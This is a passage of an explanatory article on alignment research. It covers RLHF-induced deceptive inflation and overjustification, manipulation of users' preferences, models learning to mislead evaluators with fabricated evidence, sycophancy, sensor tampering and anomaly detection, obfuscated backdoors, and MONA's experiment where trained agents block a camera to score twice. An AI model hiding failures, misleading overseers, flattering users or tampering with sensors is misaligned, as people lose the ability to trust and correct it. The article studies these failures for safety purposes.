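A more suspicious user can make the agent do too much. Suppose CUDA works only 20% of the time, so that trying to install it scores −1 on average and the agent should stop after the drivers. A user who is 75% suspicious values the log from stopping there at −5, because it looks like a hidden failure. RLHF then selects the agent that tries CUDA and shows the errors, which lowers the real value by 2 points.

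Lang and colleagues call this *overjustification*, which means giving up some true performance to avoid looking worse than one is. Formally, the policy has a lower average underestimation error than the alternative, but also a lower true score. They compare it to a doctoral student who has an hour a week with an adviser and could cover last week's work in 15 minutes. If the student spends the whole hour on it, the adviser learns more about that work, but there is no time left to plan the next steps. Overjustification makes the readings more accurate, so it isn't sensor tampering. It is more like a sensor upgrade that takes more effort than it is worth.

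Lang and colleagues prove that whenever RLHF selects a worse policy over the best one, at least one of the two problems must occur. The proof assumes unlimited feedback and that the same events always produce the same log. If J is a policy's true average score, and E⁺ and E⁻ are the average overestimation and underestimation errors, its apparent score is J + E⁺ − E⁻. The selected policy has a higher apparent score than the best one but a lower J, so it must have a higher E⁺, which is deceptive inflation, a lower E⁻, which is overjustification, or both.

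Sometimes no level of trust leads to the best behaviour. In another example from the paper, an agent installs Python and may then add the NumPy package. A successful NumPy installation leaves no message unless the agent asks for a long log, which the user dislikes. Suppose the installation works 80% of the time, Python is worth 1 point, NumPy adds 5, and a failure and the long log each subtract 1. The quiet installation is best, at 4.8 points on average. But its success leaves the same log as skipping NumPy, and its failure leaves an error message, so the quiet installation always looks worse to the user than skipping NumPy. RLHF selects the agent that skips NumPy if the user thinks there is more than a 60% chance that silence means success, and the agent that produces the long log if the user thinks the chance is lower.

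Training could account for the user's limited view. When Lang and colleagues gave the training process the simulated user's exact beliefs, the process found the best policy in three of four test cases where ordinary training had failed, though they attributed one success to luck. In the fourth case, the agent still hid errors. A successful CUDA installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so the feedback couldn't show how the user would value each outcome separately. Developers also wouldn't know a real user's exact beliefs, which vary from person to person.

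The analysis leaves out an AI that simply tells people how things went, such as one that manages someone's savings and assures them that the savings are growing. It also assumes that the user always wants the same things.

### Bob before and after the conspiracy videos

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) drops the assumption that people's wants are fixed. Its model adds a *cognitive state* θ to the usual description of an agent's surroundings. This state covers anything about a person that affects how they evaluate events, including preferences, beliefs and moods. Each θ has its own reward function R_θ, and the AI's actions can change θ as well as the outside world. The same action can therefore score differently depending on which version of the person judges it.

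In one example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing at each step. Bob starts out disliking them, so he scores each showing at −100 and each step without one at 10. One showing turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores each further showing at 100 and each step without one at −100. If Bob scores each of three steps by his preferences at the start of that step, showing him conspiracy theories every time totals 100 (−100 + 100 + 100) and leaving him alone totals 30. The same three showings total −300 if the original Bob scores them all and 300 if the converted Bob does.

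Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding whose judgement should count. The table shows the result for Bob over three steps if he initially dislikes conspiracy theories.

| Rule | What happens to Bob | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| *Real-time reward*: the person at each moment judges that moment | The AI converts him | Rewards turning people into someone easier to please |
| *Final reward*: the person at the end judges everything | The AI converts him | Ignores every earlier objection |
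| *Initial reward*: the person at the start judges everything | The AI leaves him alone | Can lock in early views or make the later person miserable |
| *Natural shifts*: the person judges as they would have without the AI | The AI leaves him alone | Gives up on AI that helps people improve their judgement |
| *Constrained real-time reward*: the AI must not change how the person develops | The AI leaves him alone | May allow the AI to do almost nothing |
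| *Myopic reward*: only the next step counts | The AI leaves him alone | Weakens the AI and can still favour clickbait |
| *Privileged reward*: one chosen version of the person judges everything | Depends on the choice | Somebody has to choose |
| *ParetoUD*: no version of the person may end up worse off than without the AI | The AI leaves him alone | Often allows only inaction |

They conclude that each rule either permits unwanted influence or is too cautious to be practical. Even the initial-reward rule can encourage influence. In their example, Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life. An AI that follows his initial wishes pushes him to become a poet and keeps him one, even after he wants it to stop.

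Carroll and colleagues think current systems resemble some of the riskier rules. Recommender systems that count clicks as they happen resemble real-time reward. RLHF resembles final reward, because people judge a chatbot's answer after reading it, when any flattery or false confidence has already influenced them. These comparisons rely on simplifying assumptions, and the examples show that each rule can fail, but not how often it would.

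### Teaching and persuading

Most people would want the AI to leave Bob alone, and under five of the eight rules it does. But Carroll and colleagues describe another case with the same numbers. Diana is tired and scrolling on her sofa, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. While tired, she scores a nudge at −100. Once she is full of energy, she wants the AI to nudge her, even when she will be tired and won't want it.

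Diana's case is mathematically identical to Bob's, so any rule that uses only the numbers must treat them the same way, even though many people would say that the trainer should nudge Diana. The five rules that protect Bob also leave Diana on the sofa. Privileged reward can treat them differently, but only if somebody has already decided that the energetic Diana and the original Bob are the ones to trust.

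Education raises the same difficulty. A pupil who hates piano practice may be grateful for it ten years later, but a cult recruit who objected at first may also be grateful after ten years of persuasion. We can't tell the two cases apart by the early objections or the later gratitude.

Teaching is easier to tell from mere persuasion when there is a fact to check. Suppose someone teaches the user in the CUDA example that there has often been a failure when a log is silent. The lesson changes the user's beliefs, but anybody can confirm it by looking at the computer. If it raises the user's suspicion from 25% to 75%, the agent's best apparent score falls from 5 to 3.5, so an agent trained on this user's approval would have a reason not to give the lesson. Checking the facts could show whether conspiracy videos are accurate, but not whether Bob ought to enjoy them.

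Carroll and colleagues doubt that developers could avoid the problem by finding a person's one true set of preferences. Philosophers have proposed relying on an ideal observer who is fully informed, impartial and calm, but nobody can become such an observer to give feedback. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people often help each other in acceptable ways without a theory of whose wishes should count.

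### Evaluators who approved wrong answers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether RLHF could make a model misleading without anyone intending it. They used two small models that are now well out of date. One, based on Llama 2, answered questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) by picking one of two answers and arguing for it. The other, based on DeepSeek-Coder, wrote Python programs.

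For the question task, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's ratings of similar arguments and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare models. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for each problem, because a pilot study had shown that people mostly checked programs with a few simple tests. They then recruited 35 freelancers, who had three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 students, who had ten minutes for each program.

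| Task and source of reward | Rise in human approval | Wrong outputs that people approved before RLHF | Wrong outputs that people approved after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The share of correct outputs barely changed. The question-answering model fabricated more convincing evidence, sometimes including statistics. The programming model's faulty programs became harder to read but often passed every test the evaluators wrote. The evaluators spent slightly longer on these programs than on the earlier model's, so they were not being lazier.

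Wen and colleagues also tried a detector for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. It had almost perfectly identified flawed programs from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write them, but it did little better than chance on the model trained with RLHF.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll cast serious doubt on part of this evidence in their 2026 paper *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They found that the training code had cut the passages so short that about 86–88% of the questions were unanswerable. The reward models were never given the passages, so they could reward an argument only for sounding right. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, the model learned to give the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

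They then reran the version with general preferences, using the full passages and a newer model, Llama 3.1, which they asked to reason step by step. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%. When they went back to the shortened passages and kept the other changes, the model learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. The missing text was therefore not the only cause of the original result.

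Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the study with human evaluators or rerun the other two versions. In the programming task, the code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions, a less severe fault that could still have affected the results. The original experiment is therefore weak evidence about well-run RLHF. It is better evidence of what happens when a model can't find the right answer and its grader can't recognise one, so training can only make the answers sound more convincing. Developers may face that situation again with tasks too hard for people to check.

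Chandna and colleagues accept that training on approval can create a reason to mislead people, and write that this has already happened in commercial systems. They attribute those cases to feedback from users, who may simply enjoy flattery, and distinguish it from feedback by paid evaluators, whose job is to look for mistakes. *Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (2026) cites OpenAI's withdrawal of overly flattering updates as a sign that optimising for short-term approval can work against users' longer-term interests.

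*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 50% more often than people did, even when users mentioned manipulating or deceiving someone. The flattery also made users trust the models more. If users reward flattering answers and developers train on those ratings, models could become even more flattering. But the study compared finished models with people, so it can't show how much of the flattery came from training on approval. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) suggests another possible source, because its models became more inclined to agree with users after being trained for a warm manner rather than for approval.

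### Asking people the AI has not influenced

One proposed answer is to rely on the judgement of people whom the AI has not influenced. The natural-shifts rule is a version of this. It relies on what Bob would have thought if the AI had done nothing, so the AI gains nothing by converting him.

However, somebody has to estimate this alternative history, and Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that it can be hard to say what "doing nothing" means for a real system. This gets harder as more people use the AI. If everyone in a city has talked to the same assistant for ten years, nobody there can say what they would have thought without it. The rule also doesn't help Derek if he would have kept his ambition anyway.

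People can also be wrong without an AI's influence. A user who had never dealt with the agent would still misread the log that hides the CUDA failure. To judge well, the user would need to know what really happened, so this answer depends on eliciting latent knowledge. Christiano and colleagues argue that honest answers to even very narrow questions may be enough to define an acceptable goal for a powerful AI. The AI might say whether CUDA is installed or whether the diamond is on its pedestal, and leave people to decide what they want.

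This would need an honest reporter, and nobody knows how to guarantee one. True answers can also mislead if the AI influences which questions people think to ask. Some of the questions that matter here aren't narrow. An AI could list every video it showed Bob, but whether it manipulated him depends partly on what counts as manipulation.

The Alignment Research Center's 2026 overview suggests a more modest form of deference. The AI would keep its user safe, help them learn about the world according to their current preferences, and leave hard questions to the person they later become. Users may therefore learn a great deal before they have to decide. But by then they will have spent years with the AI, and the proposal doesn't specify which influences during those years would disqualify their judgement. Following a conspiracy theorist's current preferences about what to learn could also entrench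 their views.

### Separating the act from its judge

According to the overview, this plan needs *decoupled feedback* to keep the AI from influencing the user's verdict. A training algorithm called decoupled approval is based on the same idea.

Suppose Bob has a twin who shares his original tastes and never uses the recommender. If the twin scores the videos, three showings of conspiracy theories get −300 however much Bob comes to enjoy them, so the AI has no reason to change his tastes. But if Diana's equally tired twin scores the trainer, each nudge gets −100 and Diana stays on the sofa. A twin who already exercises might approve of the nudges. Decoupling removes the AI's incentive to change its judge, but the outcome still depends on which judge is chosen.

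The twin also has to find out what the AI did. If the AI writes the report, it can mislead the twin just as the log misled the user. If the twin watches the same videos as Bob to rate them, the videos may convert the twin too.

The overview suggests that mechanistic anomaly detection, if it works, might help identify a good goal for an AI. Developers can at least describe the normal reason for a good picture from a camera, but a person's normal reasons for approval would have to include hearing a new argument and changing their mind. A persuasive falsehood can win approval in the same way.

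## Primes and the numbers that pass for primes

A detector that looks for unusual mechanisms works only if true and faked readings differ inside the model in a way that a reasonably fast procedure can find. In an article for the Alignment Research Center, Christiano looked for a case where this condition might fail. The closest example he found comes from tests for prime numbers.

### Why 561 passes

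Finding the divisors of a very large number can take too long, so mathematicians use faster tests that look for a sign that the number is prime. The Fermat test for a number n raises a random smaller number a to the power n and divides the result by n. If the remainder is a, n passes. For example, with a = 2, 7 passes because 2⁷ is 128, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 7. With the same a, 9 fails because 2⁹ is 512, which leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by 9.

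Every prime passes for every a. Nearly all numbers that pass are prime, and most of the rest fail when you try another value of a. *Carmichael numbers* aren't prime but pass for every a. The smallest is 561 (3 × 11 × 17).

If p is a prime that doesn't divide a, then a raised to the power p − 1, or to any multiple of p − 1, leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by p. The prime factors of 561 are 3, 11 and 17. For these, p − 1 is 2, 10 and 16, which all divide 560. So if a factor doesn't divide a, dividing a⁵⁶⁰ by it leaves 1, and a⁵⁶¹ leaves the same remainder as a. If the factor does divide a, both a⁵⁶¹ and a leave 0. Since a⁵⁶¹ and a leave the same remainder when divided by each of the three factors, they also do when divided by 561, so 561 passes.

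A prime n passes for a simpler reason, because its only prime factor is n itself, and n − 1 always divides n − 1. Primes and Carmichael numbers therefore pass for different reasons, but the Fermat test's calculation does not distinguish them.

### A search that finds the impostors

Below one million there are 78,498 primes and only 43 Carmichael numbers. Someone who tested random numbers could assume that every number that passes the Fermat test is prime and almost never be wrong. That assumption becomes unreliable when they search for a number that passes and also has some property that is rare among primes but common among other numbers. Suppose that one prime in 100,000 has the property and half of the Carmichael numbers do. Below one million, we would then expect about 21 Carmichael numbers that meet both conditions and fewer than one prime.

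In an extreme case, someone asks for a prime above 2 that is one more than a cube. There isn't one, because m³ + 1 always equals (m + 1)(m² − m + 1). But a search that tries 9, 28, 65 and so on until a number passes the Fermat test for every a will stop at 1,729, which is 12³ + 1, or 7 × 13 × 19. It passes because 6, 12 and 18 all divide 1,728.

Christiano's analogy matches each part of this story to a part of the sensor problem.

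| Numbers | Sensors |
|---|---|
| Random numbers often pass the Fermat test | Cameras often show smiling faces |
| "This number is prime" explains the passes | "These people are happy" explains the pictures |
| Carmichael numbers also pass | Faked cameras also show smiling faces |
| The search adds property P | The search adds that the AI must be able to carry out the plan |
| The search returns a Carmichael number | The search returns a plan that fakes the camera |

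The vault's predictor had to represent the screen in front of the camera. Here, the predictor might forecast smiling faces using a calculation that works the same way for real people and for a fake. It would still forecast correctly that the fake will look good, and the planner needs only that forecast to choose the fake. But in some sense the predictor wouldn't represent the fact that anyone had tampered with the camera, so it couldn't report the tampering even if it were honest.

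Christiano finds this situation extremely weird. He still wants to rule it out, because an AI could disempower humanity this way without knowing it. He is also reluctant to call it anything other than an alignment failure while "knowledge" remains such a vague concept.

### The test that catches 561

The Miller–Rabin test exposes Carmichael numbers by halving the exponent. If n is an odd prime, the only remainders whose squares leave 1 are 1 and n − 1. So if a raised to some even power leaves 1, halving the power must give 1 or n − 1. With n = 561 and a = 2, the remainders are:

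| Power of 2 | Remainder after dividing by 561 |
|---|---|
| 2⁵⁶⁰ | 1 |
| 2²⁸⁰ | 1 |
| 2¹⁴⁰ | 67 |

The square of 67 is 4,489, which is 8 × 561 + 1, so it leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 561. If 561 were prime, 1 and 560 would be the only remainders whose squares leave 1, so 561 isn't prime. The calculation also gives its factors, because 66 × 68 is a multiple of 561, and 561 shares the factor 33 with 66 and the factor 17 with 68. For any odd number that isn't prime, at least three-quarters of the possible values of a show that it isn't.

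Primes are therefore not a counterexample. Christiano knew of no case in which two clearly distinct mechanisms produce the same output and no known efficient method can tell them apart. He still doubted that distinct mechanisms can always be distinguished, so he gave only about a 20% chance that a principle that would rule out sensor tampering is true.

One reason is that the claim would apply to every possible circuit, with consequences for number theory as well as neural networks. The lack of a counterexample is also weak evidence, because nobody has defined "distinct mechanisms" precisely enough to look for one. Finally, some calculations respond to a hidden structure without revealing it. For example, a determinant (a number computed from a grid of numbers) can show that it is possible to pair every worker with a suitable job, without giving the pairs.

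A better test may also exist but be too hard to find. Mathematicians had the Fermat test long before they discovered a reliable alternative in the 1970s. Training might likewise produce a predictor that relies on something like the Fermat test, without ever reaching the more complicated procedure that would separate real cases from fakes.

Christiano would be more optimistic if someone could describe a better test as a small edit to the Fermat test. One candidate is a randomised version of the AKS test, which replaces a with a + X, where X is an unknown. With a = 1 and the prime 5, (1 + X)⁵ is 1 + 5X + 10X² + 10X³ + 5X⁴ + X⁵, and dropping multiples of 5 leaves 1 + X⁵. For 4, the same procedure leaves an extra 2X². Although the edit looks small, an automatic method for finding such edits would have to discover something fundamental about primes without using any facts about numbers, which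 he calls "a tall order".

### What else would stop working

If no efficient test could separate real readings from fakes, the problem would extend well beyond mechanistic anomaly detection. Even a perfect method of rewarding honest answers couldn't train a reporter to do something that no efficient program can do. Interpretability, the study of what networks compute internally, would face the same limit, just as a researcher can understand every step of the Fermat test and still not know whether a number that passed is prime.

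Another proposal is *debate*, in which AI systems argue opposing sides and a person judges. Debate requires reasoning that people can follow with help, but the best planner might depend on an opaque predictor. Christiano thinks debate might then produce a less capable AI rather than one that tampers. That could still be catastrophic if other developers used the stronger planner.

He doesn't think this would make the problem hopeless in practice. Even in fairly pessimistic cases, developers might be able to manage it for a long time, perhaps even for systems well beyond human ability. They would need to use some fact about sensor tampering other than that it has a distinct mechanism.

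### Making sensors harder to fool

One such fact could be that tampering is harder than doing the task. Developers could install many redundant sensors, attack them to find their weaknesses, and use other AI systems to help. Christiano points out that it is hard to imagine a human rebellion today that succeeded and left no trace. The overseers could also be very cautious, reviewing the recorded actions and readings and rejecting any plan with an avoidable oddity. They could watch especially for plans that create another agent to do the tampering.

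A cryptographic tag inside the diamond might also help. It could use a secret key to answer a new challenge in every frame of video, so a thief couldn't pass off old footage as live. But a thief who removed the tag and left it on the pedestal could still take the diamond undetected.

Christiano has two main objections to relying on hardened sensors. First, the predictor might treat a "sensor reading" as whatever ends up in a file in a data center. An AI that seized the data center could then write any reading it liked, however secure the cameras were. Second, he is frightened by a world where the most capable AI systems would tamper if they could, and only the balance of physical power stops them. A mistaken assumption or an outside shock could upset that balance.

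Developers might settle for sensors that nobody can fool by accident. Carmichael numbers show how this could help. Below 10²¹, about one number in 47 is prime, but only about one in 50 trillion is a Carmichael number, so trying numbers at random would almost never produce one. Someone can make one deliberately by finding a k for which 6k + 1, 12k + 1 and 18k + 1 are all prime and multiplying the three together. (With k = 1, this gives 7 × 13 × 19 = 1,729.) Anyone who does this knows the factors, and so knows that the result isn't prime.

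The hope is that an AI would similarly have to represent tampering to aim for it. The part of the AI that proposes plans might then contain the distinction between tampering and real improvement even if the predictor didn't. But if a predictor can forecast success without separating the mechanisms, a proposer might be able to suggest successful plans without separating them either. Christiano considers this the main obstacle to the approach. He couldn't easily turn the prime example into such a case, which is mildly encouraging.

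An AI can always tamper in at least one simple way, by building another agent to do it. A planner might find this strategy by accident, however good the sensors are. But the new agent would still have to tamper deliberately, so a method for dealing with deliberate tampering that worked on the original AI might also work on the new one.

### Checking that the AI knows

Developers could also aim to catch only the tampering an AI knows about, and check separately that it understands what is going on. This needs a definition of knowledge that covers every dangerous case. Christiano suggests that being prime is close to a bare fact with little internal structure, unlike a room with people in it. A model with a detailed mechanical understanding of faces, light and cameras might have to represent a screen differently from a face. Developers could monitor whether their models have that kind of understanding,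 or whether it is becoming harder to get them to answer questions about the world. He calls this approach "more of a vague catch-all" than the other two.

Evidence from current models is somewhat encouraging. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), from Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking. The researchers used it to build real-time detectors. For the cheating they studied, the model does seem to represent the difference. But such a detector would find nothing if the model didn't, and that is the case Christiano is worried about.

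Models' written reasoning may become less useful for this check. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Anthropic's interpretability team used to concentrate on fully understanding how networks work. It now gives more attention to research that could help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, including monitors that read a model's internal activity.

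### Backdoors that the code doesn't reveal

Theorists have obtained exact results on a related problem. A *backdoor* is a change that makes a model misbehave on a particular input, called the trigger, but behave normally on almost all others. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies backdoors as a game between an attacker and a defender.

The attacker begins with a function that answers 0 or 1 to every input. A trigger is then drawn at random, and the attacker writes an altered function that gives the opposite answer on the trigger but differs from the original on at most a tiny share of inputs. The defender receives either the original function with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, and must work out which after reading the function's entire description. The trigger has to be random because an attacker who could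 choose it could make the two cases indistinguishable.

With unlimited computing time, the defender nearly always wins if the share of inputs with altered outputs is small enough for the type of function. The defender collects the suspect function's outputs on random inputs, which will rarely include the trigger, and uses them to predict its output on the input in question. The defender repeats this with new samples, takes the majority prediction, and rejects the input if the function's actual output differs. A fast version works for any type of function that a program can learn efficiently.

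Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no fast defence works for circuits in general. The attacker can hide a backdoor so well that no efficient defender does noticeably better than random guessing. The attack uses *obfuscation*, which scrambles a program so that its code reveals nothing useful beyond what the program does.

Each altered function has a fast test for misbehaviour, which is to check whether the input is the trigger, so this result isn't quite the counterexample Christiano was looking for in 2022. But the defender can't find the trigger by reading the code, which makes the result closer to his other worry, that a good test might exist but be too hard to find.

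Ordinary training probably wouldn't produce such a construction, though Christiano and colleagues think it much more plausible that a trained model could be obfuscated in a looser sense. Developers have an advantage over the defender in the game because they can watch the model being made. In the proof, a defender with the secret key used to build the function could easily find the trigger. The Alignment Research Center's 2026 overview therefore proposes monitoring training and recording each new piece of structure as the model learns it, because recovering everything from the finished model may be infeasible.

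For some simple functions, a defender can catch a backdoor by looking at the mechanism. A *decision tree* applies a series of yes-or-no tests to an input until it reaches an answer. A backdoor that affects very few inputs has to involve a long chain of tests in either the original tree or the altered one, and random inputs rarely get that far. In a tree with 1,000 possible endpoints, at most about one random input in a million goes through 30 or more tests. The defender can therefore count the tests an input goes through and reject it if there are too many.

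A similar check can fail on logical formulas. The paper gives an example, found by Thomas Read, of a formula with a backdoor on a single input. Each part of the formula receives every combination of its inputs at least one time in eight, so the trigger doesn't give any part an unusual combination. Rewriting the formula in an equivalent form exposes the special case. A detector may therefore need the right description of a mechanism to detect an anomaly.

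### Does every coincidence have a reason?

The common-cause test for two sensors requires an explanation of why they agree, and nobody has shown that a large network's behaviour always has an explanation. Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025) precisely states a simplified version of this question. It starts from the mathematician Timothy Gowers's proposal that an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason.

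The conjecture concerns *reversible circuits*, which turn each string of 0s and 1s into another and never give two strings the same result. The strings have 3n digits, and the coincidence is that no string ending in n zeros produces another that does. If n is 10, 1,048,576 inputs end in ten zeros, and a random scrambling would give each about a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that does too. It would produce about 1,024 such outputs on average, and the chance of producing none is about 1 in 10⁴⁴⁵. Some circuits produce none for an obvious reason. For example, a circuit that flips every digit turns the final zeros into ones.

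According to the conjecture, there is a fast checking program that accepts a reasonably short explanation for every circuit with this property. For 99% of random circuits, the program accepts no explanation. If the 99% were 100%, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which implies that every logic puzzle without a solution has a short proof that it has none. Most complexity theorists doubt that NP = coNP. Requiring only 99% makes the conjecture much weaker, because the program may sometimes accept a plausible explanation for something false.

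In the LessWrong version of *A computational no-coincidence principle*, the center describes its belief in the conjecture as at least partly "load-bearing" for its agenda, though it hadn't worked on the conjecture directly for a while. The center may lose faith that neural networks are explainable in its sense if the conjecture is false. Even if it is true, work will remain, because an explanation for good readings doesn't necessarily distinguish genuine readings from faked ones. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* proves that a weak form of the conjecture implies much stronger ones under a plausible extra assumption, so disproving a strong form would then also disprove the weak one.

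Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, take a step towards applying the conjecture to real networks. A version for neural networks needs a baseline where different inputs give nearly independent outputs, so that a pattern across many inputs would be surprising. They show that very wide networks with random weights have this property only if the function applied at each neuron is nonlinear and averages zero over normally distributed inputs. Tanh meets this condition, as does ReLU with a constant subtracted. Their proposed coincidence is that no input in a given set makes all the outputs negative. Because these networks are untrained, the result is a baseline and leaves the question open.

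### A principle without a precise statement

The hope of distinguishing mechanisms still has no precise statement of this kind, and work on it is "mostly on the back burner", according to the Alignment Research Center's 2026 overview. Even "mechanistic" is defined only informally, roughly as never assuming that unseen behaviour resembles behaviour already seen. It would break this rule to conclude that the next number to pass the Fermat test must be prime because all the earlier ones were.

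The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) sets a concrete target for the center's newer work on predicting networks, which is to do better than running them on random inputs. Its *matching sampling principle* holds that some mechanistic method can always estimate a computation's average output at least as well as random sampling. Researchers there had hoped to prove that such a method could always do strictly better, which would have let them search for methods that beat sampling by the required margin without first defining "mechanistic".

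In December 2026, Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues reported in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* that this stronger conjecture is very likely false. An internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to a closely related statement, and the researchers verified it in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Another weakness of the proposed substitute was that some known non-mechanistic methods often beat sampling by the same margin.

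Hilton and colleagues consider this only a small setback for the matching sampling principle and the center's wider agenda. They regret spending about a person-year on a formal problem when it was predictable that AI would soon have a good chance of solving it. They have since put more effort into conceptual work, which would include defining "distinct mechanisms".

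## A blocked camera in a simulated room

Detectors can miss tampering. Developers would depend on them less if they could train an AI so that tampering earned it no reward. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues tested such a method at Google DeepMind in *MONA* (2025). One of their tests used a small simulated room called Camera Dropbox, based on a toy model that Armstrong published in 2015.

### One box or two

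The room is a four-by-four grid with an agent and two boxes that it can push. The bottom-left corner has a hole, and a camera at the right-hand end of the bottom row points along the row at it. The developers want the agent to push exactly one box into the hole. The episode (one run of the task) ends when the camera detects a box entering the hole, or after 50 moves if it detects none.

The agent gets 1 point for each box that goes in and loses 0.01 points for each move. If it first pushes a box in front of the camera, the episode continues after a box goes in, so the agent can push in the other one too. Suppose the honest route takes 6 moves and the route that blocks the camera takes 15. The honest route earns 0.94 points (1 − 0.06) and the other earns 1.85 (2 − 0.15). The researchers also kept a score that the agent never saw, which deducts a point for every box after the first, so the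 second box cancels out the first.

This agent gains from blocking the camera because a blocked camera can't stop it. Unlike the planner in the vault, it gets no points for what the camera shows, so the trick is closer to covering an alarm than to hanging up a photograph.

### Rewarding one move at a time

Ordinary reinforcement learning strengthens actions that lead to reward, even if the reward comes much later. For an action at step i, the quantity to maximise is rᵢ + rᵢ₊₁ + … + r_T, the sum of all rewards from that step to the end. The point for the second box therefore reinforces the push that blocked the camera many moves earlier.

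MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The optimisation is myopic because training reinforces each action based only on that action's reward, not on later rewards. The approval is non-myopic because an overseer forecasts how much the action will help later. The overseer makes this forecast without waiting to see what happens, and training adds it to any immediate reward.

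For this experiment, the researchers simulated the overseer. They computed an ideal policy that pushes in just one box, and used its expected score from each position as the forecast. Suppose the agent is six moves from finishing honestly. A good move leaves five, so its reward is 0.94 (−0.01 for the move plus a forecast of 0.95). A push that blocks the camera and leaves an honest agent seven moves from finishing gets 0.92 (−0.01 plus 0.93).

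| Next move | What ordinary training counts | What MONA counts |
|---|---|---|
| Towards finishing honestly | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Blocks the camera | 1.85 | 0.92 |

David Lindner, one of the researchers, explained the result to Filan (2025) in *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*. The ideal policy would never push in a second box, so a forecast based on that policy assigns no value to blocking the camera to make a second box possible. The overseer only has to see no use for blocking the camera, and doesn't have to recognise it as tampering.

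Farquhar and colleagues formalize the argument with a causal diagram. An agent has an incentive to control something if a path leads from its action, through that thing, to a reward in its training objective. In ordinary reinforcement learning, such paths run through every later state and reward. Under MONA, they run only through the action's immediate result, immediate reward and approval. The agent therefore still has an incentive to make its current action look better than it is. It might also block the camera by accident, or because the first step of a multi-step trick happens to look useful.

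### What the agents did

In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) reports the final rates from data that DeepMind released. The researchers had trained neural networks for about a million steps.

| Training | Blocks the camera and scores twice | Pushes in one box | Fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% | 0.7% |
| MONA | 0.0% | 99.9% | 0.1% |

Because Heath used the original data, these figures confirm the published result but don't replicate it independently.

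Farquhar and colleagues tested whether MONA worked only because its agents never discovered that they could block the camera. They started with an agent that always blocked it. Training with MONA stopped this in about as many steps as a new agent needed to learn the task.

The researchers also varied the horizon, which is how many moves ahead the training counted. With a perfect forecast, a horizon of one move was enough for the intended behaviour, and agents began to block the camera once the horizon was long enough to include the payoff from blocking it. When the researchers added random errors to the forecasts, agents needed a longer horizon to do the task at all. According to Lindner, roughly 5 to 15 moves still worked. In a version where blocking the camera took two or three boxes, longer horizons were safe. Developers of a real system wouldn't know how many steps the easiest trick takes,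 so they would have to guess cautiously.

### What MONA gives up

Under MONA, the agent in this room loses only a second point that nobody wanted it to have. The loss in measured performance was larger in another experiment, where a language model summarised invented loan applications and then accepted or rejected each one from its summary alone. The applicant's nationality always predicted the answer that earned the reward, while income and expenses predicted it 70% of the time. The developers didn't want the model to use nationality, and a monitor penalised summaries that mentioned it.

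With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model scored almost perfectly. It described the same finances more favourably for a Welsh applicant than for an English one, and the monitor didn't detect this. With MONA, it scored about as well as a model can without using nationality. Its measured accuracy was almost 30 percentage points lower only because it no longer used information it was supposed to ignore.

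The more serious drawback is that MONA may also prevent good plans that no overseer can foresee. Farquhar and colleagues think it would have made it difficult or impossible for AlphaGo to learn move 37 of its second game against Lee Sedol in 2016, which surprised experts and turned out to be brilliant. Filan, who follows computer Go, was less sure, because Lee and the commentators took the move seriously once they saw it. People can often recognise a good idea they wouldn't have had, so MONA could still produce agents much better than their overseers, though how much better is an open question.

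In early 2025 Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of the time, because developers could probably still detect and correct reward hacking before it did catastrophic harm. They intended it for much more capable systems.

### Where the forecast comes from

MONA's protection depends on the overseer judging an action without using its real consequences. In one version of the loan experiment, the researchers let a fixed copy of the model make the decision and used the result as approval for the summary. The agent learned to influence the copy through the tone of its summaries, and nationality again affected the decisions.

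A prediction market could cause the same problem. Traders might notice that a summary hints at nationality and correctly predict a high score without telling the overseer why. Filan pointed out that an overseer is at risk only if they foresee the high score but don't understand how it comes about. Lindner expected this to be uncommon when a person simply thinks through the consequences.

The vault's owner is in this position, able to see a forecast of a good picture but unable to follow the plan. If the planner proposes a whole plan at once, MONA treats it as a single action and doesn't remove the incentive to fake the picture. The owner would have to divide the plan into steps small enough to judge, and approve each step because it made sense rather than because the final picture looked good.

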